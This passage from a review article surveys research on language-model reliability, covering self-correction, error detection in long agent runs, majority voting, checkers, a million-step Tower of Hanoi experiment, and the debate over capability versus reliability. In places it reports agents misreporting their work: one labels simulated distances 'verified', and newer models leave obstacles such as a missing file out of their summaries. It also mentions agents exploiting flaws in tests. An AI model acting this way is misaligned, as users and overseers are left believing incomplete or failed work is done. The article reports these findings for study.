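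The effect was much smaller for errors the models had made themselves. When Tsui presented these uncorrected errors as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest. The 64.5% figure therefore measures a difference between two experimental conditions, not how often self-correction fails in ordinary use.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in June, in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, but asked for a new reply in every condition. A wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, appeared in the model's own chain of thought, and the researchers then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the claim word for word, labelled as a user's message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the replies contained an explicit statement that the claim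 was wrong.

On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B never identified the error without a repeated claim. It did so 60% of the time when the repeated claim was labelled as coming from the user and 87% when it was labelled as coming from memory. The study covered 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems each, and at least one label made a statistically significant difference in ten of them. In further tests, Qwen2.5-72B identified the error 17% of the time without a repeated claim and 70% with the memory label. Putting the claim in neutral tags accounted for 23 points of this 53-point increase, so part of the benefit came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. A warning that the arithmetic might be wrong lowered the rate from 17% to zero.

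The labels made little difference to the final answers. The models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one, so Chen and colleagues mainly measured whether a model reports finding an error, while Tsui measured whether it reaches the right answer.

Tsui's training experiment suggests that models fail to correct themselves partly because they have seen few examples of self-correction. The relabelling study points to a different cause, since it shows that the apparent source of a claim affects whether a model singles it out for criticism, even when the model has to reply and the instruction is the same.

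Chen and colleagues also argue that the word "Wait" matters less than the label, since starting a user's message with it didn't improve results. But Tsui put the word in the model's own reply, where it directly affects what the model writes next. In two small models, Tsui found that "Wait" barely changed the internal activity associated with who was speaking, so the word and the label probably work differently.

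### Training models to correct themselves

One obvious way to teach self-correction is to train a model on examples of corrected mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a set of competition problems. Before the training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% on a second attempt, because it corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

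Training on examples produced a gain of at most 1.8 points between the first and second attempts. One version of the model stopped changing its answers between attempts, so it no longer spoiled correct answers or repaired wrong ones. The training examples also contained the original model's mistakes, which differed from those the trained model made.

Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. During training, a program compares the answers with the key, but the finished model gets no such help. The training has two stages:

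1. The model earns a reward for a right second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. Without this constraint, it could earn the reward by improving its first answer and then copying it.
2. The model earns rewards for both attempts, plus a bonus for improving from the first to the second.

On MATH, the original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, while the trained model's rose by about 4.4 points. Most of this 15.6-point improvement came from eliminating the original model's loss on the second attempt.

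DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned to correct itself within a single chain of thought. Its reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct final answers. A chain that catches a mistake is more likely to end in a correct answer, so this kind of training favours rechecking without a separate reward for it.

In Tsui's tests, reasoning models fixed planted errors by rechecking. Several of these models most often began their continuation with a word like "Wait", and their blind spot was close to zero or negative. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 91% of the time after an error in its own reply, compared with 57% for DeepSeek-V3, its conventional counterpart. But adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's rate to 90%, so for errors like these, the training seems to have taught R1 when to recheck more than how to solve the problem. In a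 small extra test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 identified the wrong claim every time, however the claim was labelled.

It is less clear how well reasoning models correct their own mistakes. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared 11 self-correction methods and found that they improved the accuracy of reasoning models only slightly and took much more time. The models may already have fixed everything they could during their chain of thought, or they may have been unable to recognise the errors that remained.

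On easy questions, longer reasoning removed the errors GPT-6.2 Astra made only on some runs but hardly affected the ones it made every time, which fits both explanations.

Tie and colleagues report larger gains when they average over all the models they tested, most of which were conventional. The largest was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where average accuracy rose from 18.6% to 31.3%. But GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The starting average was lower than that, which suggests that many of the first answers were unusable, perhaps because of their format, and that the gain came partly from producing usable answers. The GPQA average also leaves out the weakest method, a version of Reflexion without tools, which lowered accuracy on five of the six tests where they tried it.

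### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, obtained much better results than Huang and colleagues, again without external feedback. They chose tasks where they expected a second look to help, such as finding true-or-false values that satisfy every part of a logical formula. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula part by part. When the models reviewed their answers, DeepSeek V3.1's score on this task rose from 78.6% to 92.7% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65%.

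The study lists how many answers each model changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Dividing these by the number of wrong and right first answers gives the repair and spoiling rates:

| Model | Formulas: repaired | Formulas: spoiled | Reasoning: repaired | Reasoning: spoiled | Expert exam: repaired | Expert exam: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 15% | 24% | 10% | 63% |
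| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 14% | 24% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 22% | 7% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 24% | 25% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 9% | 0.5% | 16% | 27% |

The reasoning column covers the open-ended questions in BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems. The expert exam is the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. Stav and colleagues used an older version of Gemini Pro for that exam.

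On the formulas, the models corrected at least half of their errors and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. On the expert exam, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, yet every model's accuracy rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 11% right at first, so it had few right answers to lose. It abandoned most of them, so many were probably guesses, and the review let it guess again. A higher score after a review is therefore not enough to show that a model has found its mistakes.

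The gains were larger on the kinds of BBEH problem whose answers were easier to check. This helps explain why the results differ so much from those of 2023, although the models are also newer. Stav and colleagues did not test whether the same computation would have helped more if used another way, such as answering several times and taking a vote.

The strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained only 1.4 points on the open-ended reasoning problems, where it repaired a smaller share of its errors than any other model. Stronger models may make fewer but deeper errors, which a review is less likely to fix, but these results don't show that Gemini Pro's errors are deeper than those a weaker model would make on the same questions. A strong model's remaining errors are mostly on the hardest questions, so the models' repair rates aren't directly comparable. Gemini Pro also repaired 25% of its errors on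 the multiple-choice problems from the same collection, more than every model except Flash Lite, and all of its few errors on the formulas.

### First mistakes in long agent runs

An agent gets more chances to notice a mistake because its tools return results as it works. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run, defined as a step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. Language models then judged whether the agent later acknowledged the mistake.

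After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. When they did notice, it was usually because an error message had appeared. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Agents that noticed more of their mistakes did not always repair more of them. In software engineering, agents overlooked 76% of first mistakes when reasoning, but they still solved the task 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues explain that failing tests reveal problems the agent has missed, and passing tests confirm the repair. In computer use, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because the environment gave them less help in finding a solution that worked. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

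Finding the first mistake is hard even for a model that reads the finished run. The best of six leading models identified the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. This is far better than guessing, since the runs averaged about 30 steps, but the difficulty that Tyen and colleagues found with short puzzles in 2023 was still present in long runs in 2026.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the error behind the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error was already present when it entered or appeared before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. Sometimes an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on regardless. For example, one agent assigned to check results noted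 that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

In 34 runs the agents responded, usually by changing the plan or trying again, but none of these responses fully removed the error. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

This finding is compatible with the 30.5% recovery rate in the September study, though it sounds much worse. Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, and a run in which the agents had fully repaired the error would probably have succeeded and so been left out. Their study describes failed recovery and can't show how often recovery works. Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and the researchers had not yet had people check a sample of it. In 59% of the runs where they could compare the two, Claude placed the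 original error within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked.

### Noticing an error and reporting it

Both studies of agents infer what an agent noticed from what it wrote, so an agent that silently worked around a problem could count as not having noticed it. Chen and colleagues' models often did something similar, calculating the right value without mentioning the wrong one.

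A silent repair may be good enough for someone who needs only the final number. It's less satisfactory if the wrong figure has already gone into a report or another agent has used it. It's worse still if the agent neither fixes the problem nor reports it, because the user may believe the work is complete.

OpenAI found more omissions of this kind in two tests of its newest models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work, but more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. These results don't show that the new models are worse at noticing problems, because a model can receive an error message and still leave it out of its final summary. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that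 the models often had the information and could report it when told to.

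## Catching errors by voting, splitting tasks and outside checks

A model that misses its own errors can still be part of a reliable system if the surrounding software catches them. The software can run the same question several times and compare the answers, split a long task into small pieces, or pass the output to a program that checks whether it is correct. Success depends mostly on whether the errors are independent and whether anything outside the model can verify its answers.

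### Majority voting

Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, and the software asks it three times and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong if two answers are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are. With independent errors, the chance of this is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

If a model answers a two-option question three times, with independent errors at rate e, the majority answer is wrong at a rate of 3e² − 2e³. Voting therefore cuts a 1% error rate to 0.03%, leaves a 50% rate unchanged and raises a 60% rate to 65%. When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half of the votes, as long as it gets more than any single wrong answer.

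The calculation applies to each question separately. Model B from the first section, which solves every task 80% of the time, would reach about 90% with three votes and approach 100% with more. Model A, which always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100, would stay at 80%.

Voting became a standard technique after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The method randomly samples several chains of thought from a model and keeps the most common final answer. The paper reports large gains on every task for all four models it tested. Voting probably helps because chains with different mistakes tend to reach different wrong answers, while correct chains reach the same one.

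Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. They had Gemma3 12B answer each turn several times without a chain of thought, using as many tokens in total as a chain of thought would have taken. The majority answer was only slightly more accurate than a single answer, and much less accurate than the model's answers with a chain of thought. The repeated answers may often have been wrong on the same turns, because they all started from the same context, including any earlier mistakes, and none had room for intermediate steps.

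### When the votes share a mistake

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes shared mistakes with a simple formula. On a fraction π of questions, every voter fails. On the rest, each fails independently with probability a. For a majority of three, this gives

error rate = π + (1 − π)(3a² − 2a³)

If each voter is wrong 10% of the time and half of those errors are shared, π is 5% and a is about 5.3%. Three votes then reduce the error rate only to 5.8%, and no number of votes can bring it below 5%.

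Agreement among a model's answers is weak evidence that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 students from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question. On the difficult science questions of GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when asked for a chain of thought, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. These are conventional models from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current reasoning models.

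Using different models as voters helps only if they fail on different questions. If two models each picked a wrong answer at random on a question with three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more errors in common. When both models in one pair of related Llama models were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

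*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but that is weak evidence of knowledge, since 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

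A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in the group, because weaker models can outvote it. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a set of 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 10 percentage points below the group's best model on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier mix. Among six models of similar accuracy, however, votes by three different models beat votes over three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The gain was smaller on mathematics and could have been due to chance there.

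### Repeated attempts with a checker

A vote discards a right answer that appears only once in 100 attempts, but a checker that recognises right answers can keep it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how often at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k). DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the software faults in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time repaired 43% with a single attempt.

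If every fault had been equally hard, 27 attempts would have repaired 99% of them. The much slower rise means the model had a fair chance on some faults and almost none on others. Brown and colleagues found that the share solved often grew by roughly the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled.

The 56% is useful only to someone who can pick the working repair out of 250 candidates, most of them wrong. Automatic tests can often do this in programming, and a proof checker can do it in formal mathematics.

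A checker also has to be very accurate if right answers are rare. According to *Odds Law* (2026), passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the checker's likelihood ratio, the chance that it passes a right answer divided by the chance that it passes a wrong one. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the checker passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 1, so about half of the accepted answers are still wrong. A second, equally accurate check would raise the share of right answers to about 99%, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. Making more attempts raises the chance that some answer passes without making an accepted answer more likely to be right.

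### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined voting with an extreme form of task splitting. They used the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading reasoning models had failed almost every time with more than about six disks when they wrote out the whole solution themselves.

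The new system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small conventional model, and repeated the same procedure for every move:

1. The software gives the model the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. It asks for one move and the position that results.
2. It discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has at least three more votes than any other.
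4. It gives the winning position to a fresh call, which sees none of the earlier work.

The fresh start keeps the context short and free of old reasoning, so the model has no earlier mistakes to imitate. But a wrong position would still carry forward, and the system has no way to go back, so every one of the million votes has to produce the right move.

Discarding overlong or badly formatted replies helps mainly by reducing mistakes that several votes share. About one in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model misread which disks it could move, found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. When Meyerson and colleagues repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps.

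If a single reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins by a lead of k is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the task without an error. For 20 disks, the results are:

| Error rate per reply | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
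| 0.1% | practically zero | 35% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 1% | practically zero | practically zero | 34% | 98.9% |

This is LeCun's formula with a much smaller error rate. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, s, but if single replies are wrong 0.1% of the time, each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate per step by about 1,000. To keep the same chance of success, the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s. A task of a billion steps would need a lead of four instead of three, and would cost about 1,300 times as much as a task of a million.

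The saving depends on keeping each call short. With an error rate of 1% per step, only about one reply in 23,000 would get 1,000 moves in a row right, and the cost of the whole task would include all the wrong replies generated before enough answers matched. By the paper's cost formula, that total would be about 17,000 times the cost with one move per call.

The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move, using more than three million calls. Nearly every step was settled within the first few votes, but step 10,241 took 18. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong replies the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of one peg, for the top disk. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, where the top disk was actually number 2. The model wrote disk 13 at one end of the list in some of these replies and at the other end in the rest, so the software counted them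 as two different answers, which may have helped the right answer win.

### Was the task too easy to split?

One objection is that the researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. The strategy reduces each step to a simple rule. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model needs to know only the current position and the last move, whereas work on a legal case or a large program can rarely be done with so little context. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the whole puzzle.

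Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test execution separately from planning, and that the strategy is the one language models most often suggest themselves. They agree that code could solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test how far a model can get by working through the steps itself.

Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small experiment without supplying a plan. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini had to split a multiplication into simpler problems, vote on how to split it, solve the parts, and vote on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This answers part of the objection, although there are well-known ways to split multiplication. The researchers leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split this way, or whose split would take too much computation to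 find.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a more damaging problem on a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces on a single row have to change sides. They gave OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, on low effort, the strategy and had each call handle one move. For each move, they sampled answers until one led by three votes. The model completed 76% of puzzles that take 143 moves, 16% of those that take 168, and none of those that take 195.

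A few moves caused most of the failures. On these, the model was wrong more than half of the time and kept making the same mistake, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Typically, it left out a piece when copying a long row of identical red ones. GPT-5.2 failed every 255-move puzzle with this method but completed 96% of those with 288 moves, presumably because the longer puzzle happened to avoid its difficult positions. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes positions easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces in Checkers Jumping too, but did not test this.

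Their remedy gives the model slightly more context. When the one-step votes disagree, the software prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and uses these longer replies to vote on the disputed move. On the 195-move puzzle, this raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76% but used nearly five times as many tokens. In one test, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. The method can't correct a mistake on which all the first votes agree, because the software requests longer replies only when those votes differ.

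Different models also struggled with largely different moves in this puzzle, so a mixed group might have avoided some of the failures. This is more hopeful than the result on Colombian law, and it suggests measuring how much models' errors overlap on a given task before relying on a vote.

### Seventeen million lines of checked proof

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, all written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

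If each line had an independent chance of containing a fatal error, that chance would have to be below about one in 25 million for the whole proof to be right half the time. The model didn't have to be that accurate, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and whoever is writing the proof can then replace it. A long output can therefore be entirely correct even if its drafts contained many mistakes.

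Lean's kernel is a small program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules, regardless of how plausible the step sounds or who wrote it. It therefore doesn't share the model's mistakes in the way that a second language model might. The kernel could have a fault of its own, so mathematicians also used checkers that other people had written independently. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the release that Lean's kernel had accepted every file and that two independently written kernels had accepted the full proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result the next day and found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the checking programs determined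 the results.

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't confirm that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. As the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, the statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

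The release also proves a more general hypothesis, about a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, using statements of its own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, changing "greater than 0" to "greater than or equal to 0" would include points the hypothesis isn't meant to cover and make the statement false. Nobody could then have proved it, so the mistake would have been discovered. A statement that was accidentally too weak would be more dangerous, because it could have a valid proof without expressing the full hypothesis. The kernel would accept that proof, and only a careful reader would notice the mistake.

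A correct proof may also be hard to learn from. A shorter version of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks also confirmed it. But Rubinstein's 265-page draft for human readers, dated 22 November, still assumed thirteen hypotheses without proving them.

### Work that no program can check

Software tests cover only selected cases, so a program can pass them all and still fail in a case that nobody thought to include. An agent that keeps trying until the tests pass may also exploit a flaw in the tests instead of solving the problem.

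Much other work has no such test. A program can confirm that a clause quoted in a legal opinion appears in the contract, but not that the advice is sound. Voting is also difficult because two good opinions rarely match word for word, so a person or a model has to judge whether they agree. Splitting the work requires a similar judgment about what information from the other parts to include with each part.

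People can check a model's answers, but they often miss errors. In the *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues, participants accepted roughly 10 to 40% of wrong answers as correct. Even if such people accepted every right answer, their check would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 2.5 to 10. For a model that is right half of the time, between 9 and 29% of the answers they accepted would still be wrong.

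## Whether the limit is one of reliability or of capability

When a model solves a task on some attempts and fails on others, some people conclude that it can do the task, but not reliably. Others reply that a model that can't do a task reliably can't really do it. The choice between these views affects what developers do next, because running a model again takes far fewer resources than training it to do something new.

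### The argument from a single success

The case for blaming reliability has three premises:

1. The model sometimes succeeds at this very task, with the same wording and under the same conditions.
2. A single success shows that a system is able to do a task.
3. A system doesn't gain and lose an ability from one attempt to the next.

The model is therefore able to do the task even when it fails, so its failures must come from unreliability.

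The argument resembles a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, what they do with that knowledge on a given occasion. People can perform poorly without lacking competence. In an extreme example from *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, a person who can read is unable to read a page because something blocks their view of it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, which may fail a test because of superficial constraints on showing their competence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank in which the incidental demands of a test hid what language models could do. GPT-4's results on short sums fit this description, since its score rose from 58% to 100% once it could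 write out the steps.

The comparison with a reader whose view is obstructed is weaker when only the random choice of tokens changes between a model's attempts. The obstruction is separate from the reader's ability to read, but if a model gives a wrong digit a probability of 30%, the network itself computed that probability. It is more reasonable to blame the random draw when the right token has the highest score, because a lower temperature would then remove the error.

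Luck is also a problem for Premise 2, since a right answer to a multiple-choice question may be a guess. But the shortest solution to the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 127 moves, and a program that picked legal moves at random would produce it about once in 10^60 attempts. A single success therefore rules out luck, although the model may have memorized the solution, which is widely available online.

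A right answer can also come from faulty working. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) checked the written steps behind answers to long multiplications. For products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size the model had not seen in training, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the steps. Those answers do not show that the model could carry out the procedure.

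Several recent definitions of capability therefore require more than one success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of solving them. A task is out of reach if the chance is practically zero, and the model has a stable capability only if the chance is above a much higher threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. Results on tasks between these two levels are highly variable. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance to stay well above a baseline and to be robust to small changes in wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly looks for consistent patterns of failure across groups of similar questions, because a model may fail a single question due to unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads its answer.

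### Prompts that contain the answer

Capability is judged under favourable conditions, but a prompt can help the model too much. If the prompt states the answer, a correct reply shows only that the model can copy it.

One way to check whether a prompt reveals part of the answer is to see whether the same wording would help with any question of the kind. The instruction that raised Claude's score on the car-wash question to 85% passes this check. However, even a fixed prompt can reveal something if all the questions are alike. Every item in Tsui's test of self-correction contained an error, so the added "Wait" was always a correct hint that something needed changing. A fair test would also include correct answers, for which the hint would be misleading.

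A prompt can also supply part of the solution. If it contains a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a correct answer shows that the model can follow the strategy, but not that it could have found one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which a prompt or a direct adjustment of the network's activity can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. A model that follows a strategy it could not have found has a latent capability to execute the solution, but its capability to plan one may be absent.

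Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. The condition that it tries preserves Chomsky's idea, because a failure doesn't count against a model that wasn't attempting the task. But the requirement of reliability contradicts premise 2. On this definition, a model that solves a task once in 20 attempts doesn't have the capability, even if the one success wasn't an accident.

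### The argument from repetition

The opposing argument makes reliability a kind of ability:

1. Doing something every time, or a thousand times in a row, is itself a task, and a harder one than doing it once.
2. The model usually fails at this harder task, even under good conditions.
3. A system that usually fails at a task under good conditions lacks the ability to do it.

Unreliability is therefore a lack of ability. People often talk about ability this way. They would say that a pianist who gets through a piece without a mistake one night in five can't play it yet, and an airline would not say that someone who lands safely 99 times out of 100 can fly its planes.

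Premise 1 is more convincing when steps depend on each other than when they are separate jobs. If a model has to process a thousand separate invoices, the 700th is no harder than the first, and a thousand copies of the model could each take one. METR would not count such work as one long task. In a puzzle with a thousand moves, each move depends on the position the earlier ones produced, so the model needs the extra skill of keeping track of that position. The models Sinha and colleagues tested lost accuracy when a task required this skill. The argument therefore identifies something the model can't do well when steps are dependent, but only describes low reliability in other words when the jobs are separate.

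Each argument can also always be answered with the other. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right, with independent errors, completes a thousand steps 37% of the time, so by the argument from a single success it has the ability to do the thousand-step task too. A defender of the argument from repetition can answer that completing a thousand steps every time is a still harder task. The two sides disagree only about which task counts as the real one, since they accept the same success rates.

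Failures of reliability and failures of capability need different remedies. Rerunning a model and voting on or checking its answers can fix most of its errors if it is usually right, but a model that never succeeds needs training, a tool or missing information. Calling both failures a lack of ability hides this difference. However, further training can also make a model more consistent, and rerunning doesn't help once an agent has sent a payment. The difference in remedies makes the distinction useful, but it doesn't show that a network contains two separate things called capability and reliability.

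### How many failures a rerun would fix

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. This could mean that GPT-5 solved half of the tasks of that length every time and the other half never, or that it solved each of them half the time. METR reports that the results fell between the two. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of them, failed on every run for about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

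If GPT-5 solved each of the mixed tasks half the time, then half of all its runs failed, and two-thirds of those failures were on tasks it never solved. Rerunning a failed task would have worked one time in six. The argument from a single success would apply only to the mixed tasks, which account for a third of the failures. The true share is probably a little higher, because GPT-5 may be able to solve some of the other tasks occasionally. METR normally runs each task six times, and a model with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs 53% of the time.

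Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the same division for several models. They split the error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes on every run, to 1, when all the error comes from variance.

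In the programming tests, each result is a pass (1) or a fail (0). Suppose a program passes a test in 27 of 30 runs. Its average result is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total error is 0.10. The error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total error, which is 90%.

For one pass-or-fail test with success rate p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total is 1 − p, so the error-incoherence is p. Across many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass on a new run. The error-incoherence is 0% for model A from the first section, which always fails the same 20 tasks, and 80% for model B. Under the assumption above, it would be about 17% for GPT-5 on the METR tasks.

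On multiple-choice questions, a high share of variance in a model's error is weaker evidence of ability, because inconsistent answers can come from no ability at all as well as from an unreliable one. A model that knows nothing and picks at random from four options is wrong 75% of the time, yet half of its error is variance under the squared-error version of the measure.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

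Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 answers per question. Across questions, error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Models reason longer on harder questions, so more guessing on those questions could explain much of this increase. The researchers therefore also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median were substantially more inconsistent than those with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

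Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of thought may therefore reflect a model's difficulty on that attempt rather than cause its inconsistency.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, inconsistent errors made up a smaller share of all errors in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their inconsistency (variance).

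Results from averaging answers support the claim that the two kinds of error need different remedies. When the researchers averaged the probabilities from several o4-mini answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. If an error of 0.10 consisted of 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance, averaging nine answers would reduce it to 0.02. If it consisted of 0.09 squared bias and 0.01 variance, averaging nine answers would reduce it only to about 0.091.

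Critics objected to the word "incoherence" and to the conclusions about size. They pointed out that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent, while an excellent model whose few errors were random would count as highly incoherent. Hägele and colleagues accepted this, stressed that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not their number, and used the term "error incoherence" in their revised blog post. One critic also noted that the paper's summary emphasised larger models becoming less coherent, although Gemma 3 models became more coherent with size on four of five groups of questions. The researchers replied that their survey and the small networks showed a clear rise in incoherence, but they now describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

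Another critic questioned the comparison of short and long answers to the same question. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can lead to any of them. The difference could therefore come from the questions instead of the models, and the experiments can't rule this out.

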